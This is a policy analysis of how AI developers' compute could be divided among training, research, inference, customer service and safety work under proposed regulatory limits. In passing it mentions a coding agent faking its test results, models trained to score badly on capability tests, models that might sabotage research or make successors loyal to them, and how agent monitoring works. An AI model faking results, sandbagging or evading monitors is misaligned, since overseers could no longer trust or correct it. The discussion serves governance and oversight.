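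The MiniMax figure is the least certain because much of it depends on one video model, Hailuo 02. Training that model cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million, and this range is equivalent to 4 to 36 per cent of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. Without the Hailuo models, the median share for final runs falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. This understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves the research behind them in the total. If Hailuo 02 and the other models both cost as much as the upper ends of these ranges, final runs would have taken more than half of MiniMax's spending. That is unlikely, but it makes the conclusion that final runs took a minority of spending less certain for MiniMax than for OpenAI and Z.ai.

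Z.ai's share has a different bias. The company reported what it paid others for research compute but not the cost of research on its own hardware, so its total was somewhat higher than reported. The share for final runs may therefore have been lower than 12.3 per cent.

These are also shares of spending, and Denain and Wu warn that shares of FLOP would be different, since experiments achieve lower utilisation than final runs. If final runs take 10 per cent of the money at 25 per cent utilisation, and all other research runs at 5 per cent, then final runs account for 36 per cent of the FLOP. With MiniMax's 22.6 per cent, the same assumptions give 59 per cent. These are extreme cases, since few companies would run all their other research at such low utilisation. Still, a limit set in FLOP on the assumption that final runs are a tenth of research could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

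A regulator also can't work out a company's research compute from the size of its final runs. A company that spent $50 million on final runs would have an R&D compute bill of about $520 million at OpenAI's ratio and $220 million at MiniMax's. Denain and Wu suggest that such differences may arise because companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which methods work, and so need fewer experiments of their own. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's ratio is close to OpenAI's, which doesn't fit, and with only three companies to compare, the explanation remains a guess.

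### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most recent division for a frontier company, though it is incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* sets out these figures, in billions of dollars:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 100% |
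| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 66% |

The top two rows come from the filing, and the bottom two are estimates by the journalist, Shane Downing. The figure for serving customers is the company's "cost of revenue", an accounting line that can include expenses other than compute. External serving therefore took at most about 27 per cent of the total if only paying customers count, and up to 34 per cent if free users count as well. A rule that reserves compute for "outside customers" would have to specify whether free users are customers, since including them raises Anthropic's share by as much as seven percentage points.

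The share for paying customers had been 44 per cent a year earlier. It fell while revenue grew fourteenfold, partly because serving became much more efficient. In its filing, Anthropic describes an environment in which "customer demand exceeds available compute", so it was doing research with compute it could have sold.

MiniMax and Z.ai spent an even smaller share on serving customers. In Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, inference made up about 21 per cent of MiniMax's combined spending on R&D compute and inference in the first nine months of 2025, and 5 per cent of Z.ai's in the first half of that year.

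The $5.93 billion is a minimum for everything other than external serving, but the amount that went to capability research could be well below it. The figure also includes safety research and tests for dangerous abilities, which Anthropic doesn't report separately, and Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff, such as helping a researcher write training code or someone in the legal department summarise a contract. Nobody outside the company can tell how large these parts are.

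### The same figures under a 70 per cent floor

The AI Futures Project gives example floors of 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. Within Anthropic's $8.95 billion total, the first floor would have required $6.27 billion, more than double the $2.38 billion to $3.02 billion it spent on external serving. Another $2.24 billion would have gone to safety research, leaving $0.45 billion for capability research, office use and everything else.

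The share of the $5.93 billion remainder that was safety research meeting the rule's conditions is not public, but it makes little difference to the size of the cut. If none of it qualified, Anthropic would have had to cut the whole amount by 92 per cent to fit into the 5 per cent class. If a third qualified, which is a generous assumption, the rest would still have had to fall by 89 per cent. The share does matter a great deal to how much new safety research the company would have to find.

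The 70 per cent floor by itself is much easier to meet, because a company can use more compute to serve customers instead of cutting research. With $5.93 billion of other uses, Anthropic would have needed to spend $19.8 billion on compute in six months, including $13.8 billion on external serving. It reached that rate almost at once, spending $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone. Had it used all the additional compute for customers, it could have met the floor, measured in dollars, without cutting any research. But half of the third quarter's spending was on more expensive short-term compute, so its chip-hours grew less than its spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, so such opportunities will recur as long as that growth continues.

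Keeping the same research within a 5 per cent class would have required a total of about $119 billion in six months. No company could expand that quickly, so the combined floors would force a real cut in research.

### Shared and idle chips

Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Sharing makes commercial sense because chips that customers don't need at night can run experiments. But Anthropic doesn't disclose the method it uses to divide the cost in its published accounts.

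Some chip-hours have no natural division. For example, a server may use one copy of the model to answer customers and employees at the same time. The company can split the hour by the number of tokens each group used. This is reasonable but imprecise, because a token near the end of a long conversation usually takes more computation than one in a short exchange. Auditors need the company to keep to one method, because changing it can change the shares even when the chips' work stays the same.

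Whether a company complies can depend on how idle time is counted. Suppose that out of every 1,000 chip-hours, customers use 600, research uses 250 and the chips stand idle for 150. Customer service then takes 60 per cent of all hours, but 71 per cent of the hours in which chips were in use. If the idle hours also count as customer service, because the company says it kept those chips ready for surges in demand, the share rises to 75 per cent. The company would meet a 70 per cent floor under the second and third methods but not the first.

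The company could fairly assign idle hours to whoever reserved the chips. An experiment that holds 1,000 chips while an engineer fixes a fault would count as research for the whole time, because nobody else could use them. Chips kept free for customers would count as customer service only if the company didn't use them for anything else, and hours that nobody had reserved would be a separate category. Assigning idle hours this way would give researchers a reason to release chips they weren't using.

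Spending figures don't show how much compute sat idle. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic must make many of its compute payments whether or not it uses the capacity. A chip that sits idle for a month can therefore cost as much as one that spends the month training a model.

### Chips that belong to another company

Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their compute, so you can't tell whose research a chip serves from who owns it. Rented chips are fairly easy to assign to a developer when the developer decides what they do, but harder when a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft uses them to run the developer's model for its own customers. Epoch AI notes that the developer earns money from these chips but may be unable to move them to research. Whether they are counted could change Epoch's estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by around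 10 to 25 per cent.

Anthropic and OpenAI have accounted differently for sales of their models through cloud partners. Anthropic pays for the compute and records all the revenue as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded a fifth of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's service and didn't pay for the compute. Suppose two developers each control 100 units of compute and use 40 of them to serve customers, and each has a cloud partner that uses another 25 units to serve the developer's models to its own customers. A developer that leaves out the partner's chips reports that 40 per cent of its compute serves customers. One that includes them reports 65 units out of 125, or 52 per cent, although both do the same amount of research.

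This could make a considerable difference for Anthropic. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. If the cost of serving those customers was proportional to revenue, and all of that serving ran on chips that Anthropic couldn't move to research, about $1.1 billion went to serving on such chips. Excluding that amount from both serving and the total would reduce external serving's share from 27–34 per cent to 16–24 per cent. Both assumptions are rough guesses, but the result shows that a drafting choice could change how close a company is to a floor.

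The case for leaving such chips out is that a floor is meant to keep compute away from research, and the developer couldn't use them for research anyway. An absolute cap on R&D compute avoids the question, because customers' chips don't count toward it, whoever runs them.

Google's and Meta's compute is hard to divide because each company runs a frontier developer inside a much larger business. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned chips equal to roughly 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and serves Gemini to companies. The rest is split between Google DeepMind (its AI laboratory) and uses such as recommender systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates DeepMind's share at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide mainly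 because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips.

A 5 per cent research class would allow between 50,000 and 125,000 H100-equivalents if the rule covered DeepMind's compute, and 250,000 if it covered everything Google owns. If the rule covered all of Google, the company could also count chips that it rents to other companies as service to outside customers. Some of those chips go to Anthropic, which may use them to train models. A rule would have to assign each chip to one company, preferably the one that decides what the chip computes. Epoch AI does much the same in its estimates by excluding chips that a parent company rents out.

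### Subtracting inference from the total

When a company doesn't publish its research compute, an analyst can estimate its inference compute, subtract that from the total and count the rest as research. The method is quick, but any error in the inference estimate carries over to the research figure, which also includes any compute that belongs to neither category.

Anthropic's figures for 2025 show how this happens. Epoch AI estimated the cost of inference from press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a gross margin of 40 per cent, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. It counted the other 60 per cent, $2.7 billion, as inference. The same reports put training at $4.1 billion, for a total of $6.8 billion. The prospectus later gave a total of $7.3 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

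Subtracting $2.7 billion from the new total leaves $4.6 billion, 12 per cent more than the reported spending on training. The extra $0.5 billion might equally be research, free access, office use, idle chips or an error in the earlier reports. The inference figure is also uncertain, because a gross margin can reflect costs other than compute and may leave out the cost of serving free users, which companies can treat as a marketing expense.

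Accounting categories also serve a different purpose from regulatory ones. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. An investor might reasonably count developing new models as part of the cost of keeping present customers, and the newsletter recalculates the gross margin with half of R&D moved into cost of revenue. Treating compute the same way would raise Anthropic's external share from 34 to 67 per cent, almost enough to meet the floor, without changing what any chip does. A rule's definitions should therefore refer to jobs and chip-hours instead of lines in a financial statement.

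Subtraction is still useful as a default inside a regulated company. A regulator could treat all compute as capability research unless the company's records place it in another class. This would give the company a reason to keep good records, although someone would still have to check them. Small errors would matter more under a strict rule. If a company must devote 70 per cent of its compute to customers and overstates that amount by 2 per cent, it gains about 1.4 percentage points for other uses. Adding those points to a 5 per cent research class would increase the permitted research by more than a quarter. The company should measure such a small class directly, job by job, and use subtraction only as a check.

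## Placing inference and deployments

Chips do much the same work whether a model is writing training data, helping a researcher or answering a customer, so inference has to be classified by where its output goes. That output may go to a training set, a researcher's code, another department or a customer. Some of the output that reaches customers also returns to the developer and helps build the next model.

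### Inference during training and at deployment

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) separates two uses of extra inference. At deployment, a model uses more computation on a request, and whoever made the request gets a better answer. During training, a developer has a model work longer at a task and then trains on the results. OpenAI reportedly trained its reasoning model o3 this way, using data generated by many runs of the earlier o1.

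A model gives better answers when it thinks for longer. A developer can train a successor to give equally good answers quickly, then have the successor think for a long time and repeat the process. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification, and expects that it could speed up progress while leaving governments with less information about the best models. A rule that exempted inference would leave all the thinking in this loop unrestricted.

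Ord's two categories don't cover an agent that writes training code for the company's own researchers. The agent is answering a request, as at deployment, but the answer helps build the next model. A company's accounts need at least four classes of inference:

- Making training material, which includes rollouts, synthetic data and grading.
- AI research by agents, such as writing training code, running experiments and analysing results.
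- Other internal work, for example in the finance or legal department.
- Service to people outside the company.

Under a destination test, training material and agents' research both count as capability research. Work for the legal department doesn't, although under the AI Futures Project's example floors it would have to share the same 5 per cent with them. Filters that screen customers' requests for misuse are best placed with customer service, since without customers there would be no requests to screen.

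### How much of reinforcement learning is inference

In reinforcement learning, generating rollouts usually takes longer than scoring them or updating the weights. Generation is slow because the chips produce text one token at a time and, according to *SortedRL* (2026), spend much of that time fetching the model's weights from memory.

Several groups have measured how slow rollouts are. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found earlier estimates that rollouts take roughly 70, 85 and more than 90 per cent of the time in a step, and added their own measurements. *History Rhymes* (2025) draws on experience of training large models, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives the accounts of a small project to build reasoning models for Cantonese.

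| Measurement | Share taken by rollouts |
|---|---|
| Gholipour and Assuncao, basic workload | 49% |
| Gholipour and Assuncao, longer reasoning | 58% |
| *SortedRL*, up to 16,000 tokens per attempt | 70% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, smaller and larger model | 81% and 87% |
| *History Rhymes*, up to 16,000 tokens, code and mathematics | 84% and 91% |
| *History Rhymes*, 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

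Many of these figures come from engineers proposing ways to speed up rollouts, who had a reason to study the settings where rollouts are slowest. The highest figures also describe training in which every chip waits for the longest attempt to finish. In one step that *History Rhymes* examined, the first chip to finish was then idle for about 76 per cent of the rollout phase. Still, the share clearly rises as attempts get longer, and *SortedRL* expects agents' tasks to lengthen them further.

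Grading usually takes very little time. In an early stage of the Cantonese project, it took about eleven seconds over 150 steps, out of a total of between two and a half and just over four hours. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that ordinary reward models also need little compute, because they process an answer once without generating text. A grader that writes out its reasoning before giving a mark would need far more. Both kinds of grading belong in the same category as the training they serve.

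Rollouts can account for a much smaller share of a job's FLOP than of its chip-hours because, as Denain and Wu note, inference achieves lower utilisation than training. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so rollouts account for 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 25 per cent, of the FLOP if the algorithm trains once on every token. If the developer keeps only one attempt in four, generation takes eight operations for every six of training, and the share rises to 57 per cent. A rule that exempted inference could therefore exclude 85 per cent of a job measured in chip-hours but only a quarter of it measured in FLOP.

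Even a quarter can be a great deal of compute. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4, and estimates that post-training took about 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the two assumptions above, rollouts alone would have taken between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the European threshold for a whole model.

### Four routes from customers to capability

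The most familiar way customer use contributes to capability is through training on what customers write. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in 2022, using prompts that people had typed into its online test page. Prompts are valuable because they show what people want from a model. But a company that keeps only the prompts makes no use of the answers it computed, so counting the whole session as research would overstate the compute's contribution, even though the customer's words helped build a model.

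A company can also update a model continually from live use. In 2025 the developers of the coding tool Cursor described doing this with the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. They rewarded suggestions that users accepted, penalised ones that users rejected, and released new versions during the day. Each suggestion was both a service to a customer and a training rollout, so the compute behind it can't be divided between the two uses by counting tokens or hours.

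Customers may also produce training data and return it to the developer. The AI Futures Project describes how an outside company could use a model to generate synthetic data or rollouts, filter or grade them, and send the results back, but it names no company that has done so. Generating training data with another company's model is well documented. Phi-4's developers, for example, trained on text from GPT-4o, but they used it for their own model. A floor for external inference would give developers a reason to have customers return such data, because the same compute could meet the floor and supply training data.

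The last way deployments contribute to capability gains is by bringing in money. According to Epoch AI, growth in revenue and funding has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their compute faster than the world's total has grown. Part of that compute goes to research, so a deployment can contribute even if its customers' text is never used for training.

A rule can close the three data routes by forbidding companies to train on the material. Closing the revenue route would require stopping sales, so a rule that allows sales can only limit what companies buy with the revenue, for instance with a fixed cap on R&D compute.

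### Two conditions for external service

The AI Futures Project attaches two conditions to its floor for external inference. A company would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, which addresses training material returning to the company. It would also agree not to train on customer data or any other data it keeps from serving customers, which addresses user data and live updates.

These conditions keep a customer's session classified as external permanently, whereas an auditor would otherwise have to reclassify it whenever the company later trained on its log. They also make it easier to follow IFP's suggestion of moving compute from risky research to wider use of AI, since the extra use would add less to the next model.

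The wording leaves several gaps. A company that receives data as a gift, or in exchange for cheap access, hasn't bought it. Text on the public web increasingly comes from AI systems, and a company can collect it for free. A contractor hired to write examples by hand may secretly use a chatbot. "Buy or otherwise obtain for training" would cover gifts and exchanges, but a rule-maker would probably have to allow some AI-written text in ordinary web data.

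A company can also learn from its customers without training on anything they wrote. If thousands of users complain that a model mishandles spreadsheets, engineers can create new spreadsheet tasks and train on those. Preventing this would mean forbidding the company to read complaints. It is better to allow that and count the compute used to create the new tasks and train on them, all of which is internal.

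The ban on training has a drawback for safety, because developers find new methods of misuse in customers' conversations and could otherwise use those conversations to train a model to refuse. A narrow exception could let a company use them only for that training or for the filters that screen requests. A looser exception would soon include ordinary improvements, because a model that handles difficult requests better is often better in general.

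The conditions should also apply to old logs. Otherwise, a company could obey a one-year rule, keep every conversation, and train on them all the day after the rule ends. That year's external service would then still contribute to capability. Requiring companies to delete the logs, or permanently barring them from training on logs from that year, would prevent this.

### AI research inside the company

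Recent evidence suggests that internal use matters more than it did when IFP examined the question in the summer of 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent August to October inside Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining capability on well-specified tasks at roughly double the earlier rate, though the multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR thought that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

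Outsiders can't fully examine that conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The results also come from one company. METR attributes most of the gain to AI helping researchers, and less to AI working alone. By Anthropic's index, however, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work, up from under 1 per cent in February.

When AI agents do research, an accountant has to record the compute used by their experiments as well as by the agents themselves. Suppose an agent spends ten minutes writing an experiment, using a small part of one server, and the experiment then runs on 1,000 chips for a day. Nearly all the compute goes to the experiment, but a record of the experiment alone wouldn't show that an agent wrote it. Both belong in the research class, and recording the agents' share separately would show how automated the research has become.

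A floor or a cap limits the combined compute for agents and experiments, and the company decides how to divide it. The company might respond by giving more compute to agents, if they can find more informative experiments to run on the remaining chips. A regulator worried specifically about AI systems developing their successors may therefore want a separate limit on the agents.

### Limits on the age of models

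The AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This limits which models may do research without limiting how much compute they use. The company could still train new models and sell them immediately, so the public would usually have a model before the company's own researchers could use it. The rule would also delay when models become capable enough to sabotage research or secretly make their successors loyal to them.

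Auditors would have to decide from a model's activity whether it was conducting or assisting AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. It would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. As an alternative, it suggests a limit based on a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A score relates more directly to risk than a date does, but companies could train models to do badly on the tests.

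Dating a model is also a problem because developers keep modifying their models. Suppose a company gives a ten-month-old model a month of new reinforcement learning. If the model keeps its old date, the company can put much of the latest progress into it and keep using it. If every change resets the date, the company can't correct a fault in the model its researchers use without losing access to that model for nine months.

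annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a workable answer for a shorter wait. The developer would file a hash with an auditor, meaning a short fingerprint of a particular saved copy of the weights. Nobody could use that copy internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days had passed. The number would start at 10 and might rise to 90. Further training of the same weights wouldn't count as internal use, so the wait wouldn't interrupt a training run. An auditor could release a specific copy early in an emergency, such as when a company needs a corrected model to stop a harmful one.

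Under an age limit, companies can also still run an old model for longer on each task. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference on a task can help as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute, though the gains often level off after a few more tenfold increases. If pre-training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, nine months of progress is equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in pre-training compute. Matching that progress with an old model would take between 7 and 60 times as much inference per task. This would be expensive and works best where a program can check the answer, but that includes much of the code in AI research. An age limit is therefore stronger when combined with a limit on compute.

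### Anthropic's 14 days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic committed to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment in full. Amodei calls it an experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily and lists a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors among five principles for legislation. His outline for legislation would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

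Amodei argues that AI's role in building AI ranges from ordinary tasks it has long done, such as writing code to filter data, to building its successors with no human involvement. A waiting period keeps a new model out of all capability research for a while, so a regulator does not have to decide where each task falls in that range. Someone still has to decide what counts as capability research, because Anthropic exempts work on safety, alignment and security.

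It is also unclear whether the commitment covers generating training data. If a new model spends its first week writing examples for its successor, a strict reader might call this production, not research. Amodei's wording for the proposed law would include the examples, because it covers any use that enhances the capabilities of future frontier models. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adopting this broader wording for its own 14 days.

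Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work, and that the essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log of which jobs used the new model. This is a fair criticism of the commitment as it stands, but Anthropic could answer it fairly easily by asking METR's staff, who already have extensive access to the company, to check.

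The wait is too short to slow progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland have both estimated its effect:

| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
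| 60 days | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | No estimate |

The last column is from Gould and Bostock, and the other two are from Lifland. All the estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland's estimates are medians of wide ranges. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Anthropic's commitment covers only models that advance the frontier.

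Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A simple calculation shows how much depends on "slightly". Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days, and each one lets research go g times as fast as the model before it. A wait of w days, up to 90, then costs the following amount of progress in each cycle, measured in days of work at the new model's speed:

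lost days = w × (1 − 1/g)

Under a nine-month rule, the company is always three models behind, and loses 90 × (1 − 1/g³) days.

| Rule | Lost per 90 days if each model speeds research up by 10% | Lost per 90 days if each model speeds research up by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 1.3 days | 4.7 days |
| 60-day wait | 5.5 days | 20 days |
| 90-day wait | 8.2 days | 30 days |
| Nine-month rule | 22 days | 63 days |

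The calculation does not account for lost research also delaying the next model. When models improve in small steps, even a nine-month wait reduces the company's progress by only about a quarter. If each model greatly speeds up research, the same wait reduces it by about 70 per cent. This supports the AI Futures Project's claim that an age limit has more effect when progress is faster and more dangerous. People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development might accept such a rule, because they would expect it to have little effect. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, an age limit likewise allows faster progress than the project's compute floors at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones.

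Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short and would have Anthropic stop altogether. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, the company could no longer stop its systems. Even if all progress halted during each wait, the six waits would add up to only 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is 37 days, less than half of that, because research continues in their simulation. Lifland wants a longer wait but values the 14 days partly as practice. That seems right, since Anthropic will have to find out which of its internal jobs count as capability research.

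The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the simulation that Lifland cites, delaying one run by that long slows progress by only two to three days, while a 14-day wait repeated with every new model slows it by two to four weeks. The comparison overstates the wait's advantage, because a standing rule is a stronger kind of policy than a single postponement, but it still suggests that a regulator can gain more time by restricting what new models do inside a company than by delaying a training run.

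### A coding assistant with two groups of users

Anthropic sells Claude Code to outside programmers, and its own engineers depend on Claude to write code. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic document, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's internal repositories by May 2026, up from less than 10 per cent before Claude Code appeared in early 2025. Engineers were also merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in the same period of 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of productivity.

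The product is therefore both a large external deployment and part of the research process. Either label would be wrong for the whole product, so the company should divide its usage by user and then by task. Suppose outside customers generate 92 per cent of the assistant's tokens, engineers working on models 6 per cent, and engineers working on the website and billing 2 per cent. The 92 per cent is external service if the company meets the two data conditions, the 6 per cent is research, and the 2 per cent is other internal work.

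Even 6 per cent would use up a good part of a 5 per cent research class if the assistant accounted for much of the company's compute. If the assistant took half of all compute, its research use would come to 3 per cent of the total, leaving only 2 per cent for training and experiments.

Some employees do work that serves both research and customers. An engineer who makes the model cheaper to run helps customers, and also lets the company run more research agents on the same chips. Dividing such work by time would be guesswork. It is more cautious to count it as research, because the company can use the result in research as soon as it exists. The exception is when the engineer is changing only the software that delivers the product.

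Under an age limit, the two groups might also need different models. A customer could use the newest version on its release day, while a researcher at the company that built it would have to use an older one. The company's website team could also use the newest version, as long as the team didn't work on the training code. This is awkward but feasible, since a company can control which model each employee's account can access.

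### AI developers as customers

An outside company that builds AI may buy inference for the same purposes as the seller's own researchers, running agents that write training code, design experiments and produce synthetic data. The seller can truthfully report all of this as external service because none of the results come back to it, even though the work makes the buyer's models more capable.

This matters little if the customer is a start-up fine-tuning a small model for hospitals. But two frontier developers could buy research work from each other, with each running research agents for the other on, say, 20 per cent of its chips. Both would report that 20 per cent as external service and get as much research done as if they had used their own models. The ban on buying AI-generated data would stop them from trading training examples, but it doesn't obviously cover code or advice about experiments.

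Calero's counting rule handles this better, because it includes the money a company spends on other companies' models and so would count the inference as the buyer's R&D. An auditor would have to convert the payments into compute, and could do so only roughly. If the seller keeps 40 per cent of its price as gross margin, $10 million of purchases represents at most about $6 million of compute. The simplest version of the rule would apply only to buyers that are themselves subject to the limit, so the inference bought by the hospital start-up would still count as ordinary customer service.

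An age limit has a similar gap if it applies only to a company's own models. A frontier developer barred from using its newest model for research could buy access to a rival's newest model. The AI Futures Project's wording avoids this because it covers any AI that conducts or assists AI research. Developers not subject to the rule, including those abroad, could still use the newest American models as soon as they went on sale.

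A seller can restrict such customers to some extent. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling the user. Anthropic had mentioned this in a 319-page safety document, and it promised to be more open after an outcry from researchers and other users. The episode shows that a company can at least try to sort requests by purpose, but not how accurately it does so. Customers will also object if they pay for one model and unknowingly receive another, so a rule of this kind would need to require a notice.

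Some outside developers gain from a deployed model without declaring any interest in AI research. ChinaTalk calls everything Chinese developers gain by following American ones "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, copy proven methods, and buy the same training environments at a lower price. Restricting access to a model affects only the training on outputs. The compute that serves such a customer is external under a rule meant to slow one company, but under an agreement meant to slow the whole field, some of it contributes to capability, and the seller often can't tell which part.

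## Placing safety research

Safety research is the hardest class to separate from capability research, even though a company knows far more about its own safety research than about what its customers do with a model. One experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. For example, stopping a coding agent from faking its test results makes the agent more honest and also helps it finish more of its tasks. The extra finished tasks are a capability spillover, which is a gain in capability from work done for another purpose. The size and speed of the spillover depend on the kind of work.

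### Training on human feedback

Researchers have long treated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as safety work. RLHF trains a model to give answers that score well with a reward model, which has learned to predict which of two answers people will prefer. People prefer correct and clear answers, so this training also makes the model more competent. RLHF contributes to capabilities as directly as possible, because it updates the weights of the model that the company is about to release.

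A company could try to divide the run, for example by declaring a fifth of the compute as safety work if a fifth of the prompts are dangerous requests that the model should refuse. The split would be hard to defend, since the same reward model and training code serve both groups of prompts, and each update affects how the model answers everything else. It is simpler to count all training of a model that the company will release or use as part of the final training run. But under a strict limit, such as a 5 per cent research class, teaching a model to refuse would use chips that could otherwise teach it to program, so a regulator would also need to test the finished model's refusals.

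Some researchers expect safety training to need much more compute. *High-Compute Alignment & Control* (Brown, 2025) presents McAleer's view that safety methods must scale with the compute used for reinforcement learning, because an advanced model could merely appear aligned when a weaker one checks it. McAleer's proposals include having agents compete, with some trying to deceive and others trying to catch them, and building debate between models into training. Both are reinforcement learning on very capable models, and an auditor looking only at the chips could not distinguish them from capability training. If McAleer is right, a safety research class that excluded all large training runs would leave out some of the most important work.

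### Interpretability

An interpretability experiment doesn't change the model it examines. Its findings add to capability only if someone uses them to train a model differently, so the spillover is less direct than with RLHF and much less predictable.

Safety research can contribute a lot to capability gains. OpenAI has brought in researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, as outside assessors. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the main objective of Goodfire's assessment includes monitoring and debugging training runs. Debugging helps safety, because a fault in training can produce a model with dangerous habits, but it also saves compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had trained its Astra model on more than 100,000 GPUs. If engineers used an interpretability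 tool to find a fault in a run on 100,000 chips five days sooner than they otherwise would have, the company would save 12 million chip-hours, and the tool might have used a tiny fraction of that.

Most interpretability experiments will not produce such savings. A workable rule would put the experiments in the safety class and count any use of the resulting tool on a live training run as part of that run.

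### Automated monitoring

Monitoring software watches what AI agents do and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. In August 2026, OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. For Astra, the company extended the requirement to all inference with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute cost of the work it covers.

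Monitoring contributes little to capability directly, since it doesn't update any weights. It contributes indirectly if the company trains on the behaviour it catches, or if staff give agents work that they wouldn't trust them to do unmonitored. The larger difficulty is how to classify the compute that monitoring uses. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for monitored training, which requires another 8 units (20 per cent of the 40) for monitoring. If those 8 units counted as safety research, the company would be almost a third of the way to a 25 per cent floor without having done any research, and it could get closer by training more.

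Monitoring therefore belongs in the same class as the work it covers. Monitoring customers' agents counts as customer service, as filtering for misuse does, and monitoring training counts as capability research. A company with a 5 per cent research class would then have about 4.2 per cent left for the research itself. It could recover the other 0.8 percentage points by switching the monitors off, so the rule would have to make monitoring compulsory.

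### Training stronger models for defence

A broad enough definition of safety work includes even training the next frontier model. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. But Pachocki also considers the need for defences against other AI systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, and adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (passage quoted in Willison, 2026).

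The argument may well be right, but a regulator can't base the classification on it. If purpose alone decided the class, a company could report a whole pre-training run as safety compute because it intends to use the model for defence. Running an existing model for defence can stay outside the research class, because it makes the company more secure without changing the model. Brockman described, for example, how OpenAI used Astra to search its own systems for weaknesses and then to help fix them. Training a better model for the same job would still belong in the research class.

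### The Safetywashing study

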